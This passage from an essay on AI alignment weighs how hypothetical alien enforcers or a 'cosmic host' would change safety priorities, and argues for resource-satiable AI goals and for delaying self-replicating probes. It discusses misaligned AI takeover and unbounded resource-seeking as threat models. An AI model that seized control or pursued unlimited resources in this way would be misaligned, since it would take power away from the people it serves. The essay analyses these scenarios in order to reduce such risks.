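Preventing an AI from thinking about aliens would do the most harm if an enforcer might retaliate. An aligned AI that could not consider retaliation might recommend sending self-copying probes and provoke an attack. Its developers would have to decide whether to send probes without help from the system otherwise best able to assess the danger.

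### Making AI a good cosmic citizen

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, proposes a broader change in what alignment should aim for. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whoever has preferences that dominate at the largest scale, which could include galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods or the operators of a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, but many of its members might never be able to reach Earth. An alien enforcer would be a nearby and unusually forceful member.

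Bostrom suggests that members of the host may have developed norms, much as countries have, and that people have reason to build superintelligence that respects those norms. One reason is prudence, since humanity or its AI might someday depend on the host. He also gives moral reasons, such as a visitor's duty to follow the rules of someone else's house. A good cosmic citizen would cooperate widely and not insist that human values prevail regardless of the consequences.

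This could mean building AI with resource-satiable goals, which a limited amount of matter and energy can largely satisfy. Bostrom thinks human values are like this, since people would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 percent chance of a hundred. An AI with such goals would have less reason to fight its neighbours, and might be easier to build than one that fully shared human values. If misaligned AIs tend to want unlimited resources, the host might prefer that humans solve alignment. Bostrom allows for an exception if alignment failures everywhere produced AIs with the same goal and those AIs made up most of the host, since they might welcome another like them.

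*What can we say about the cosmic host* examines the assumptions behind this argument. Advanced civilizations would have to be rational, able to coordinate across vast distances and interested in what happens far away. Some of their preferences would have to be binding on us or wise for us to follow, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false. For example, civilizations might withdraw, lose interest in others or shut down for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing is more efficient.

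The same essay distinguishes norms, which persist because many parties expect one another to follow them, from domination, in which a stronger party can impose a rule with almost no effort. An interdict that one ancient civilization imposed on everyone else would be domination by this definition. People would have a prudential reason to obey it, as they might obey an armed stranger, but its existence would give them no moral reason to obey.

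Developers would also find it hard to know what to obey. Bostrom thinks the host may want humans to build superintelligence, and may disapprove of delays that make it much more likely that humans never will. The machine government described earlier would want humans never to build it. Developers who wanted to respect the wishes of older civilizations therefore would not know whether to continue. Even with agreed norms, they might have trouble getting AI to adopt them. In early tests reported in *What can we say about the cosmic host*, current language models kept returning to human-centred values, and written principles did not easily change this.

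### Changes that make sense under any enforcer

The table compares how each response would change the priorities of someone who was sure to face it.

| Enforcer's response | Work that becomes more important | Work that becomes less important |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a misaligned AI | Helping people survive a takeover | Keeping a misaligned AI out of space |
| Retaliates if an AI expands | Making AI that will not expand or copy itself, even if alignment fails | Work whose benefits would come only after an AI had launched probes |
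| Bans all expansion | Improving life on Earth | Preparing to settle other stars |
| Rescues humanity | Preventing harm that the enforcer would tolerate | Preventing takeovers that the enforcer would stop |

Nobody knows which row applies, if any, so the most useful changes would help in several cases and do little harm in the others. Preventing takeovers remains worthwhile unless the enforcer would always succeed in rescuing humanity or would destroy Earth whatever humans do, because success and failure would then be equally good or bad.

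Resource-satiable goals also look useful in every case. An AI that needed few resources would be easier to deter, less likely to provoke retaliation and, if aliens blockaded the Solar System, more likely to leave Earth to its inhabitants. Such goals are therefore a better safeguard than a mere preference for staying in the Solar System, which could leave the AI competing with humans for everything inside it. They would help even if no aliens existed, because the AI would have less reason to take over.

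People who had solved alignment could also wait before sending out self-copying probes. By Ord's figures, waiting a few centuries would reduce the reachable volume very little, and it would give an aligned AI time to search the Solar System for signs of an enforcer. The main risk is that a rival on Earth might launch first, so everyone would have to keep an agreement to wait.

None of these changes depends on an alien rescue, and a plan that did would be dangerous. Suppose, as before, that humans have a 50 percent chance of solving alignment, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a rescuer, which would succeed half the time. A rescue would then save humanity in one case out of 4,000. If hoping for rescue made developers slightly careless and lowered their chance of success by more than 0.025 percentage points, believing in it would leave people worse off.

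Wrongly assuming that nobody will help would do much less harm than wrongly expecting a rescue. If a rescuer exists, developers will have put some effort into a problem it would have solved. If no rescuer exists, or if the aliens nearby would only contain the AI or destroy the planet, the developers' work on alignment may be all that protects people.
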